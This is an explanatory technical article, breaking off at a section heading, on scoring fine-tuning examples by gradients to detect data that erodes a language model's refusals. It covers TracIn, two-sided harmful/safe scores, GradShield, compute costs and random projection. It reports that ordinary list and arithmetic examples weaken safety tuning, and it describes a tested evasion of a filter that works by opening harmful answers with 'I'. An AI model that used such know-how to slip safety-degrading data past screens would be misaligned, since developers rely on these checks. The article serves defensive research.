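# Scaling gradient-based safety screening of fine-tuning data: projections, low-rank gradients and proxy models

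## What does gradient-based safety screening measure?

Gradient-based safety screening checks a language model's training data before training. It gives each example a safety score, which estimates how strongly training on that example would push the model towards complying with harmful requests. Developers can then remove or review the highest-scoring examples. The method can flag examples that look harmless, which matters because some of the most damaging ones are lists of tips and simple arithmetic. The full score requires computing a vector for each example with as many entries as the model has weights, so much of the research on the method looks for substitutes that need fewer computing resources.

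Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller dataset, here made up of instructions paired with answers, usually to adapt it to a task. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the given answer, averaged over the answer's tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), so less probable answers have a higher loss. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. A per-example gradient is computed from a single example, so it determines the direction in which training on that example would change the model.

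Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can make them refuse less often, even when the data contain nothing harmful. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct using attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Fine-tuning on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the model's ASR from 2.1% to 12.7%.

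### From one training step to a score

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss on an example $z$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. One step of gradient descent on a candidate example $z$ produces the new weights

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta).$$

Now take a second example $z'$, a harmful request with a compliant answer. If the step is small, the loss on $z'$ changes almost linearly:

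$$\ell(z';\theta') \approx \ell(z';\theta) + \langle \nabla\ell(z';\theta),\ \theta'-\theta\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Putting the first line into the second gives

$$\ell(z';\theta') - \ell(z';\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta),\ \nabla\ell(z';\theta)\rangle.$$

A positive inner product therefore means that a training step on $z$ lowers the loss on the harmful answer, making that answer more probable, whatever $z$ is about. A negative one means the reverse. The approximation leaves out terms of order $\eta^2$, which are small when the step is small.

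This reasoning comes from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, who called their method TracIn. They defined the influence of a training example on a test example as the total reduction in test loss over all the steps that use the training example. If each step uses one example, these influences add up to the whole fall in test loss between the start and the end of training. To compute them, TracIn replaces each reduction with the inner product above. Replaying every step would be impractical, so the usual version sums over a few checkpoints, saved copies of the weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ from different moments in training:

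$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta_i),\ \nabla\ell(z';\theta_i)\rangle.$$

Garima and colleagues checked the linear approximation on a small digit classifier with 240,000 weights. The predicted and actual changes in loss at individual training steps had a Pearson correlation of 0.978. This supports the algebra, but it is weak evidence that the approximation holds for language models with billions of weights. Using selected checkpoints adds a separate error, as noted in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

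TracIn was built to explain models after training, whereas screening happens before it. Garima and colleagues pointed out that the same formula also works for examples that weren't used in training. It estimates the effect such an example would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used this to choose fine-tuning data that would improve a particular skill. The safety score applies the same idea to find data that would make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

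### The two-sided score

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, made the adaptation to safety. They kept only the influence at the start of training, so a single set of weights, those of the model before fine-tuning, suffices. In place of one harmful answer they used two small sets of reference examples, which they called anchors. The harmful set pairs harmful requests with compliant answers. The safe set pairs the same requests with refusals, or with explanations of why the model will not help. Averaging the gradients within each set gives two vectors, $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$, and a candidate with gradient $g(z)$ receives the score

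$$s(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

Averaging the reference gradients reduces computation, because each candidate is compared with two vectors instead of every reference example. The formula also simplifies to $\langle g(z),\, g_{\text{harm}}-g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$. The harmful and safe answers respond to the same requests, so subtracting their average gradients cancels what they share and leaves the direction that separates complying from refusing. With unscaled gradients, $\eta\,s(z)$ estimates how much one step on $z$ would increase the log-probability of the harmful answers relative to the refusals.

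A made-up example with three weights shows why the subtraction can change a ranking. Let $g_{\text{harm}} = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (0.6,\ -0.8,\ 0)$. Both gradients have the same first entry. The second entry separates compliance from refusal, and the third is unrelated to either. Candidate A has the gradient $(0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6)$ and candidate B has $(-0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$.

| Candidate | Inner product with $g_{\text{harm}}$ | Inner product with $g_{\text{safe}}$ | Two-sided score |
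|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −0.96 | 0.96 |

A training step on B with a learning rate of 0.1 makes refusal less likely: it raises the loss on refusals by 0.096 and leaves the loss on harmful answers unchanged. The same step on A lowers both losses by 0.048, so the balance between them does not change. Similarity to the harmful gradient alone would rank A as more dangerous than B, and only the two-sided score identifies B.

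### Why the gradients need a common length

An inner product grows with the lengths of the vectors as well as with their agreement in direction. A third candidate, C, has a very short answer and the gradient $(0,\ 1.4,\ 4.8)$, which has length 5. Its raw score is 2.24, more than twice B's, although most of its gradient is unrelated to safety. Scaling C's gradient to length 1 gives $(0,\ 0.28,\ 0.96)$ and lowers its score to 0.448, below B's.

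Xia and colleagues found that examples with longer answers tend to have smaller gradient norms. The loss averages over tokens, so an example's gradient is the average of its token gradients. If the token gradients shared a common component and differed only by independent noise, averaging over more tokens would cancel more of the noise and leave a smaller gradient. Xia and colleagues offer this explanation as a sketch and doubt that the noise is independent, since the tokens in a text depend on one another.

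When they selected training data for three capability benchmarks with raw gradients, the chosen examples averaged between 11 and 20 in length, against 105 for random data. Models trained on them did worse than models trained on random data on two of the three benchmarks. Scaling every gradient to unit length, which turns the inner product into a cosine similarity, improved results on all three by 2.9 to 4.1 points. He et al. saw the same preference for short sequences in their safety work, found the resulting selections hard to interpret, and also normalized the gradients.

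The normalised score measures only how well the gradient directions agree. It no longer estimates how much the loss would change, and it discards gradient size, which may itself carry information about safety. Bach and colleagues ignored direction and ranked Dolly examples by gradient length alone. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had an ASR of 18.4% after fine-tuning on the fifth of the data with the longest gradients, compared with 12.7% for a random fifth and 5.8% for the fifth closest to the median length. The order was the same for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many of the long-gradient examples were tasks with terse answers, such as classification, so part of what normalisation removes as a length artefact may be a real hazard. Neither group compared the two kinds of score directly.

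### What He and colleagues found

The test of the two-sided score used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-tuned model that gave no fully harmful answers to 520 test requests before fine-tuning. The candidates came from Dolly and Alpaca, another public instruction dataset. He et al. first used keyword matching to remove openly harmful entries and entries that teach refusal. Their default harmful reference set held 10 examples, all about illegal activities. They computed gradients from only the first ten tokens of each answer, picked the 100 highest-scoring candidates, and fine-tuned the model on those for five epochs (passes through the data), repeating the fine-tuning with five random seeds. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted towards the ASR.

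On Alpaca, the 100 selected examples produced an average ASR of 66.5%, against 13.0% for 100 random ones. On Dolly, the figures were 53.3% and 8.2%. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the Alpaca selection did about as much damage. The Dolly result varied more across seeds, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. The selected Alpaca examples also weakened the safety of the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat.

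The study's best-known result, an ASR of 71.0% on Alpaca, comes from a method that uses no gradients. It compares hidden states, the model's internal activations, at the last token of each answer. This method did slightly better than gradients on Alpaca but reached only 31.8% on Dolly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it ranked the data backwards, with an ASR of 18.3% for its top 100 examples and 47.3% for its bottom 100. The gradient score ordered GSM8K correctly, with 53.4% for the top 100, 41.0% for a random 100 and 19.4% for the bottom 100. This consistency across datasets is the argument for spending the extra compute on gradients.

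A screening tool has to recognise safe examples as well as dangerous ones, so the bottom of the ranking matters as much as the top. He and colleagues fine-tuned on both ends, with and without the safe references:

| Dataset | Reference examples | ASR after top 100 | ASR after bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
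| Dolly | Harmful and safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With harmful references alone, the ranking was useless on Alpaca and reversed on Dolly, where the examples least similar to harmful data did by far the most damage. He and colleagues suspect that similarity to harmful data alone misses confounding factors. Candidate B above illustrates one way this could happen: an example can have nothing in common with harmful answers and still strongly push the model away from refusing. Adding the safe references corrected the order on both datasets. Even then, the bottom-ranked Dolly examples did more harm on average than random Dolly data (17.5% versus 8.2%), although results vary so much across seeds that the gap may be noise.

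The score also depends on the choice of reference examples. An earlier version of the study, *What's in Your "Safe" Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024), reports results with harmful references about hate speech instead of illegal activities. The top 100 then gave an ASR of 40.2% and the bottom 100 gave 11.1%, so the order was still correct but the gap was narrower. In a separate ablation, cutting the harmful set from ten examples to five reduced the ASR of the top 100 from 54.8% to 17.1%. With only ten references, the choice of individual examples probably matters.

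The score selected mundane examples. Of the top 100 Alpaca examples, 45 asked for a list when the references were about illegal activities, and 32 were mathematics or unit conversions when the references were hate speech. He et al. tested the list pattern by rewriting the answers of 100 random examples as lists, which raised the ASR after fine-tuning from 13.0% to 55.5%. Format alone can therefore cause much of the harm to safety, perhaps because a model that has learned to start its answers with "1." is less likely to start with an apology.

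The gradient differences behind these effects are small. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and average similarity to the harmful gradients was 0.05 for list examples, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random selections. A version of the score that takes less compute has to preserve differences smaller than 0.1.

The derivation assumes that each training step uses a single example, while real training averages the gradients of a batch. In the earlier version, the 100 top-scoring GSM8K examples did much less damage at a batch size of 50 than at 10 or 20. He and colleagues took this as a sign that small batches match the one-example assumption better. Larger batches also mean fewer steps per pass through the data, which could explain the result too.

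### How influence functions differ

Papers on screening often call these scores "influence", a word that also names an older and more expensive quantity. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a trained model's predictions would change if one training example had been absent. Retraining without each example in turn would answer the question but take far too long. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the answer by giving the example a tiny amount of extra weight in the training loss and working out how the best-fitting weights $\hat\theta$ would move. The effect on the loss at $z'$ is

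$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = -\nabla\ell(z';\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Dropping an example from a set of $n$ amounts to giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$.

Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would reduce to the inner product of the first-order score, with a minus sign because it tracks the change in loss rather than the reduction. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data by weighting directions differently, whereas the first-order score weights them all equally. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other examples. If a gradient points in a direction where the other examples' losses barely change, there is little resistance and the influence is large.

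That correction is hard to compute for a neural network. Forming and inverting the Hessian of a model with $p$ weights and $n$ training examples takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang avoided the explicit inversion with iterative approximations, but their derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss. Neural networks often violate this assumption. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) explains that the Hessian may then have no inverse unless one adds a damping term.

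The two quantities also err in different ways. Garima and colleagues object that leave-one-out estimates break down when a dataset contains near-copies. Removing one copy changes nothing, so each looks harmless even if the copies together have a large effect. Xia and colleagues note the opposite problem with the first-order score, which is equal for duplicates and treats their effects as additive. This problem matters less for screening, because the score flags every copy of a damaging example. Screening also takes place before fine-tuning, when there is no fitted model from which to remove an example.

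### GradShield: a refusal score in place of a harmful answer

The score of He and colleagues needs written harmful answers, and it treats the loss on those answers as a stand-in for compliance. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, replace that loss with a direct measure of the tendency to refuse. Their measure uses logits, the raw numbers that a model computes for each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For a harmful request $x$, they define

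$$S(x;\theta) = \text{logit}_{\text{I}}(x;\theta) - \text{logit}_{\text{Sure}}(x;\theta),$$

the gap between the logits of "I", which typically opens a refusal, and "Sure", which typically opens a compliant answer, at the first position of the response. A difference of logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The measure is therefore two-sided by construction, like the score of He and colleagues, but it compares two tokens where theirs compares whole answers or their openings.

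The score of a candidate $z$, which Hu and colleagues call the Finetuning Implicit Harmfulness Score (FIHS), is

$$\text{FIHS}(z) = \big\langle u\big(\nabla\ell(z;\theta_0)\big),\ \nabla S(x;\theta_0)\big\rangle.$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the weights before fine-tuning, and $u$ is the optimiser's rule for turning a gradient into an update. Training subtracts that update, so a high score means that a step on $z$ lowers $S$ and moves the model from "I" towards "Sure". The formula does not scale the gradients to unit length.

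Hu and colleagues chose the two tokens by tracking how models' first tokens changed as fine-tuning wore away their refusals. Before fine-tuning, "I" was the most likely first token for every harmful request they tried on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and for about 85% of them on Qwen2.5-7B. During fine-tuning on a mix that included harmful data, "Sure" replaced "I" within 10 to 25 steps, depending on the model. Hu and colleagues also tested an obvious way to evade the score, which is to begin harmful training answers with "I". They used the opening "I can help with this", and the filter still prevented most of the damage.

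They also connect the score to Koh and Liang's leave-one-out question. They consider the expected safety of a model fine-tuned without $z$, minus that of a model fine-tuned with it. They prove that this difference equals $\eta$ times the average of the inner product over the weights that training passes through, plus an error of order $n\eta^2$ for $n$ steps. The main term contains no Hessian because one example's effect on all later steps is included in the error. The result therefore covers short runs with small steps and does not require the model to reach a minimum.

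The practical formula simplifies the calculation in two more ways. First, it uses a single harmful request. When Hu and colleagues tested this on 500 candidates, scores from one request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average over nine others. Second, it uses only the initial weights, which works as long as the initial model still refuses harmful requests. When Hu and colleagues computed scores with a model that had already trained on harmful data, the separation between benign and harmful examples collapsed, and models fine-tuned on the filtered data became highly harmful.

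## Why is scoring every example expensive, and what can be saved without approximating?

Scoring a dataset involves computing each candidate's gradient, storing it, and comparing it with the reference gradients. Most developers can't store full gradients, but a one-off screen doesn't need to. Computing the gradients takes about as much arithmetic as one epoch of fine-tuning, and methods that produce the same score reduce that by at most a third.

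### What one gradient costs

Let $P$ be the number of weights. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying weight matrices by activations. In the forward pass, which computes the loss, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass takes about $2P$ operations per token.

The backward pass, or backpropagation, works from the loss back through the layers to find the gradient. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass it performs two of the same size, as *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) sets out. Take a layer that turns an input $a$ into an output $s = Wa$, and let $b$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$. The two products, in the form that *OptPipe* (2025) gives them, are

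$$\nabla_a \ell = W^\top b, \qquad \nabla_W \ell = b\,a^\top.$$

The input gradient $W^\top b$ goes to the layer below, which needs it to continue the calculation. The weight gradient $b\,a^\top$ is the part that training and scoring use. Together they take about $4P$ operations per token, which brings the total to $6P$. For a model with 7 billion weights and an example of 500 tokens, the figures are:

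| Step | Operations | Total for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | $2P$ per token | 7 trillion |
| Input gradients | $2P$ per token | 7 trillion |
| Weight gradients | $2P$ per token | 7 trillion |
| Inner product with one reference gradient | $2P$ per example | 0.014 trillion |

The count omits attention's direct comparisons between tokens, which matter more in long texts. A million such examples need about $2.1 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 29 hours on a processor that sustains 200 trillion per second. Fine-tuning on the same data for one epoch takes as much arithmetic, and Hu and colleagues likewise put the computation for their score at about one epoch.

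In practice, per-example gradients take longer to compute than this because they interfere with batching. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast when they process many examples together. Backpropagation on a batch returns the gradient of the summed loss, which is all that training needs, but the individual gradients can't be recovered from their sum. Running the examples one at a time produces them but leaves much of the hardware idle. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this is at least $B$ times slower than ordinary training with batches of $B$ examples, assuming that a whole batch takes no longer than a single example. A single long text on a large model already keeps a GPU fairly busy, so the slowdown there should be smaller.

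Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* that computing gradients for an image model took up to 10.92 times as long as forward passes alone, although the operation count predicts a factor of three. Processing examples one at a time instead of in batches could explain much of the gap. A program can instead process the whole batch and keep a separate gradient for each example, but Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* that it must then hold $B \times P$ numbers in memory, for $B$ examples and $P$ weights. At 2 bytes per number, a batch of 16 examples on the 7-billion-weight model needs 224 GB, nearly three times the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

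### What storage costs

One gradient of that model takes up 7 billion × 2 bytes, or 14 GB. Storing the gradients for a million examples therefore takes 14 petabytes, and scoring at four checkpoints would take 56. The text of a 500-token example fills about 2 kilobytes, so its gradient is about seven million times larger than the example. At 10 GB per second, reading 14 petabytes of gradients back once takes 16 days.

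### Compare once, then discard

A single comparison takes little compute, but the number of comparisons grows with the reference set. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 toxic reference texts to find the parts of a training corpus that make a model toxic. Comparing a 500-token candidate with each reference text separately would take $20{,}000P$ operations, while computing the candidate's gradient takes $3{,}000P$. With 7 billion weights, the reference gradients alone would fill 140 terabytes.

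The two-sided score avoids these separate comparisons by averaging the reference gradients. The result is exact because the inner product is linear, so one comparison with the average equals the average of all the separate comparisons. Each candidate then needs a single inner product with the vector $v = g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}}$. Coalson and colleagues compute such a difference in advance and describe the computation required as negligible. The same shortcut works for cosine similarity if the developer scales each reference gradient to unit length before averaging. It does not work for a score that takes the highest similarity to any one reference.

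The same saving is possible with influence functions. Because the Hessian is symmetric, its inverse can be applied to the reference vector $v$ instead of to each example's gradient, so $H^{-1}v$ is one fixed vector. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing training data that improves benchmark results, computes this vector once and uses it for a pool of 200,000 candidates.

Once $v$ is fixed, the program can compute each candidate's gradient, record its inner product with $v$, and free the memory. A million scores at 4 bytes each take 4 MB, and $v$ takes 14 GB. The program doesn't need to store even one complete gradient, because the inner product and the gradient's squared length are both sums over layers. It can add each layer's contribution to both sums as backpropagation reaches that layer, then divide the inner product by the length to get the normalised score.

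The saving depends on choosing the references before the pass begins. A developer who wants separate scores for, say, hate speech and illegal activities can compute both in the same pass by storing another 14 GB vector and doing $2P$ more operations per candidate. Adding a category after the pass requires computing every gradient again.

### Inner products without the gradient matrices

Discarding gradients solves the storage problem but not the batching problem. The formula $b\,a^\top$ provides a way to solve the batching problem. It is an outer product, which multiplies every entry of $b$ by every entry of $a$, so two vectors with thousands of entries contain all the information in a matrix with millions.

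Suppose one token has the input activations $a = (1, 2)$ and the output gradient $b = (3, -1)$, and another has $a' = (2, 1)$ and $b' = (1, 1)$. Their weight gradients are

$$b\,a^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b'a'^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying entry by entry and adding up gives $6 + 6 - 2 - 2 = 8$. The vectors give the same answer with less work: $a^\top a' = 4$, $b^\top b' = 2$, and their product is 8. For texts of many tokens, each layer's gradient is a sum of such outer products, $G = \sum_t b_t a_t^\top$, and the inner product becomes a sum over pairs of tokens:

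$$\langle G, G'\rangle = \sum_{t,\,t'} \big(b_t^\top b'_{t'}\big)\big(a_t^\top a'_{t'}\big).$$

Wang and colleagues call this the "ghost dot-product" because it never forms a gradient matrix. They developed it to divide the credit for a model's performance among its training examples, using the same first-order inner product as TracIn. The method works with ordinary batches because backpropagation keeps every example's $a$ and $b$ separate until the last step, when it adds the outer products. They put the reference example in the same batch as the training examples and compute all the inner products after one backward pass.

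This saves memory only when the texts are short enough relative to the layer's size. For two texts of $T$ tokens each, the method stores two $T \times T$ tables, while a weight gradient has $d_1 \times d_2$ entries, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the widths of the layer's input and output. Wang and colleagues recommend the factored form when $2T^2 < d_1 d_2$. The limit is 543 tokens per text for a 768 by 768 layer, the width of GPT-2-small, and 2,896 for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, so the method suits large models better than small ones.

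Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on one GPU and found that computing the scores during training added little to the running time and was more than 30 times faster than forming each gradient separately. They also found that the linear approximation behind the score predicted the change in loss from one training step with a relative error generally below 10%. Garima and colleagues had run a similar check on a digit classifier.

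Applying the same formula to pairs of tokens within one example gives $\langle G, G\rangle$, the squared length of its gradient. Researchers in differential privacy already used this trick, and Wang and colleagues note that combining these lengths with the inner products between examples gives cosine similarities. The normalised safety score can therefore be computed without forming any gradient.

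With averaged references, the pairwise formula is no longer the best choice. The average mixes the tokens of all the reference examples, and pairing each candidate token with every one of them would undo the saving from averaging. It is better to keep the layer's part of $v$ as a full matrix $V$ and use

$$\Big\langle \sum_t b_t a_t^\top,\ V\Big\rangle = \sum_t b_t^\top V a_t.$$

The program multiplies $V$ by the activations, then takes the inner product of the result with the output gradients. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses an expression of this form for the effect of changing a layer's weights by a given matrix. Multiplying by $V$ takes $2P$ operations per token over all layers, the same as the weight-gradient step it replaces. The total stays at $6P$ per token, but the program can process a whole batch at once without forming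 a separate gradient matrix for each example.

These identities are exact for the plain gradient, but most fine-tuning uses the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each entry of a running average of gradients by a measure of that entry's recent size, and the current gradient affects both the average and the measure. The resulting update is no longer a sum of outer products. Ding and colleagues restore this structure with a linear approximation of the scaling, and process 87.85 examples per second, compared with 25.58 with separate gradients.

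The choice of optimiser may matter more than the speed. By retraining repeatedly, Ding and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between the values of the same examples under Adam and under plain gradient descent. Wang and colleagues point out that retraining-based values are noisy, and noise alone would push such a correlation towards zero. Still, an inner product can predict Adam's behaviour inaccurately even when it is computed without approximation.

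### Two forward passes instead of a backward pass

The inner product with a fixed vector is also a directional derivative: the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes as the weights move along $v$. A program can measure that rate by moving the weights a little and looking at the loss. For a small number $\alpha$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\ell(z;\theta \pm \alpha v) = \ell(z;\theta) \pm \alpha\,\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta), v\rangle + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top H_z v \pm \dots,$$

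where $H_z$ is the Hessian of the loss on $z$. Subtracting the two versions cancels the first and third terms, so

$$\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta), v\rangle \approx \frac{\ell(z;\theta+\alpha v) - \ell(z;\theta-\alpha v)}{2\alpha},$$

with an error proportional to $\alpha^2$. The developer makes two copies of the model with slightly shifted weights and runs each candidate through both.

For the safety score, the copy at $\theta - \alpha v$ is shifted slightly towards the harmful answers and away from the refusals, and the copy at $\theta + \alpha v$ is shifted the opposite way. A candidate is suspect if the first, more compliant copy assigns a higher probability to the candidate's answer than the second copy does.

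This swaps the roles of the two datasets, as Ko and colleagues do. They ask how training on the test examples would change the loss on each training example, instead of the reverse. The inner product is symmetric, so to first order both questions have the same answer. The swap saves compute because only the few references need backward passes, while the many candidates need just forward passes, which take less compute.

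Ko and colleagues take several update steps on the references, so their loss differences also contain effects beyond the first order. These effects may help. When they added copies of test images to the training data of an image classifier, their method always ranked the copy first, while TracIn did so in at most 6% of cases. They attribute TracIn's failures to other images with larger gradients in similar directions.

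Two forward passes take $4P$ operations per token instead of $6P$. He, Jiang and colleagues use a one-sided version, which compares the shifted model with the original and has an error proportional to $\alpha$. On a model with 70 million weights, it cut scoring time from 37.6 hours to 22.5. On Llama-2-7B with LoRA adapters (small trainable matrices added to frozen weights), it saved only 3 hours out of 43, probably because backpropagation with LoRA can skip the weight gradients of the frozen matrices, so it also needs only about $4P$ operations per token.

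Using only forward passes saves memory more reliably than it saves arithmetic, because a forward pass can drop each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. Forward-mode automatic differentiation also saves this memory, and it needs no step size because it computes the exact derivative alongside each activation. But it performs three matrix multiplications per layer, which brings the arithmetic back to $6P$.

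He, Jiang and colleagues' rankings agree poorly with those from ordinary gradients, sharing only 16% to 27% of the top 10,000 candidates, where chance would give 5%. Most of the disagreement probably arises because they also estimated the reference gradient from forward passes, to avoid backpropagation altogether, using 30 random directions for each of 1,174 references. By their own analysis, the typical error of such an estimate exceeds the length of the gradient once there are more trainable weights than directions. They used about 35,000 directions in total, and their adapters have far more weights than that. A safety screen with a few dozen references can avoid this error by backpropagating through them, which takes seconds.

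Three limitations remain even with an accurate $v$:

- **No gradient length.** Two losses give the inner product with $v$ and nothing else, so the score cannot be normalised, and raw scores favour short answers. Random directions can estimate the length, because the squared directional derivative along a standard Gaussian vector averages to the squared length. But 30 of them still leave an error of about 13%, and cost ten times as much as backpropagation.
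- **Rounding.** The method subtracts two nearly equal losses. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a weight of 0.02 cannot register a change below about 0.00006, so a small shift may vanish before the forward pass begins. A large shift makes the neglected terms of the expansion matter. In one test by He, Jiang and colleagues, models trained on the selected data did best at $\alpha = 0.01$ and worse at both 0.001 and 0.1. The same $\alpha$ also governed their noisy reference estimate, so the test does not isolate the scoring step.
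- **One direction at a time.** Every further reference set needs its own shifted model and another forward pass over all the data. With the one-sided version, two reference sets already take three passes, or $6P$ operations per token. Beyond that, backpropagation is cheaper.

The score of Hu and colleagues does not use normalised gradients, so it would suit this method if the optimiser applied plain gradients.

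### When a stored index is worth having

Storing gradients brings no benefit if a developer screens one dataset once, with one model and references chosen beforehand, but it can save work if the developer later has another question about the data. Coalson and colleagues report that scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-weight model took 145 hours on an H100 GPU before they sped the process up. Without stored gradients, a developer has to repeat this computation for every new reference set.

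With an index of stored gradients, screening against a new reference set requires only computing that set's few gradients and comparing them with the stored ones. Building the index takes one gradient pass over the candidates, the same as a one-off screen, so the index saves computation once the developer needs a reference set they didn't anticipate. New candidates don't require repeating the pass over the old ones, because the developer can add the new gradients to the index or, in a one-off screen, score the new candidates alone.

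Such questions are likely in safety work for several reasons. Rankings depend on the choice of references, so a careful developer may want to try several sets. Newly discovered kinds of misuse require new harmful examples. The clearest case is an audit after training. When a deployed model misbehaves in a way no one had thought to test, the relevant reference examples did not exist at the time of screening. Wang and colleagues list the need for references before training as a limitation of their method, and suggest saving checkpoints so that the scores can be computed later. This makes a later audit possible, but the audit would have to repeat computation already done during screening.

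An index is specific to the model weights used to compute it, so a different target model needs a new one. Loading the index can also take longer than the arithmetic done with it. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found that loading already compressed gradients took about 96% of the time needed to answer a set of queries. With stronger compression, they built a reusable index of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion weights.

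Lossless storage would not make such an index practical. Storing the vectors $a_t$ and $b_t$ instead of their outer products preserves every inner product exactly, but for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, a 500-token example still takes about a quarter of the space of the full gradient. If all layers had that shape, the index would shrink from 14 petabytes to 3.4.

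## How does random projection shorten gradients while keeping their ranking?

An index of stored gradients becomes practical when each gradient takes up kilobytes instead of gigabytes. Random projection achieves this by multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix to produce a much shorter vector. Inner products between the short vectors roughly match those between the original gradients, with an error that grows as the vectors get shorter. The ranking of two examples is reliable only when their scores differ by clearly more than this error.

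### How large the error is

Suppose a candidate's gradient $x$ and the reference direction $v$ both have length 1. Draw $d$ random vectors $r_1,\dots,r_d$, each as long as the gradient and filled with entries of +1 or −1. The projection $Rx$ is the list of the $d$ inner products $\langle r_j, x\rangle$, divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The inner product of two projections is then an average:

$$\langle Rx, Rv\rangle = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \langle r_j, x\rangle\langle r_j, v\rangle.$$

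Multiplying out one term of the sum gives products of signs. A sign times itself is always 1, and the parts with these products add up to $\langle x, v\rangle$. Products of two different signs are −1 as often as +1, so the remaining parts average to zero. Each term therefore equals $\langle x, v\rangle$ plus noise. When $x$ and $v$ are nearly perpendicular, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1, and averaging $d$ terms reduces it to about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.011 for $d = 8192$ and 0.031 for $d = 1024$.

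The formula does not depend on the number of weights, so a projection to 8,192 numbers is as accurate for a model with 70 billion weights as for one with 70 million. At 2 bytes per number, each example takes up 16 KB and an index of a million examples takes up 16 GB. The full gradients of a 7-billion-weight model would take up 14 petabytes for the same million examples.

Papers usually justify the method with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states the lemma as follows: a projected length proportional to $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to preserve all distances among $n$ vectors to within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. Going from a thousand examples to a million only doubles the required length, but halving the error $\varepsilon$ quadruples it. The lemma's guarantee covers every pair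 at once, but the standard error of a typical pair is more informative for judging a ranking.

### Which rankings survive

The order of two candidates depends on the difference between their scores. If their gradients are perpendicular, the errors in their scores are nearly independent, and the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 0.016 for $d = 8{,}192$ and 0.044 for $d = 1{,}024$.

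Safety scores differ by amounts of this size. In the measurements of He and colleagues, the average similarities of list examples, mathematics problems and random selections to harmful gradients lay 0.04 to 0.09 apart. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that projection reverses the order of two candidates is:

| True difference in score | $d = 1024$ | $d = 8192$ |
|---|---|---|
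| 0.09 (list example and random example) | 2% | practically zero |
| 0.04 (list example and mathematics problem) | 18% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 41% | 26% |

Reversals between nearly equal scores do little harm when a developer removes a fifth of a dataset, because they only swap examples close to the cut-off. They matter more for a short list of the worst examples. Among a million independent errors, the largest is nearly five standard errors, or 0.15 when each gradient is projected to 1,024 numbers. An example with a true score of zero could by chance outrank a typical example on the list, which scores about 0.05. With 8,192 numbers, the largest error falls to about 0.05.

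However, all candidates share one random matrix, so gradients that point in similar directions receive similar errors. Near-copies tend to keep their order, but a whole group of related examples can move up or down the ranking together.

### Projecting the difference between harmful and safe answers

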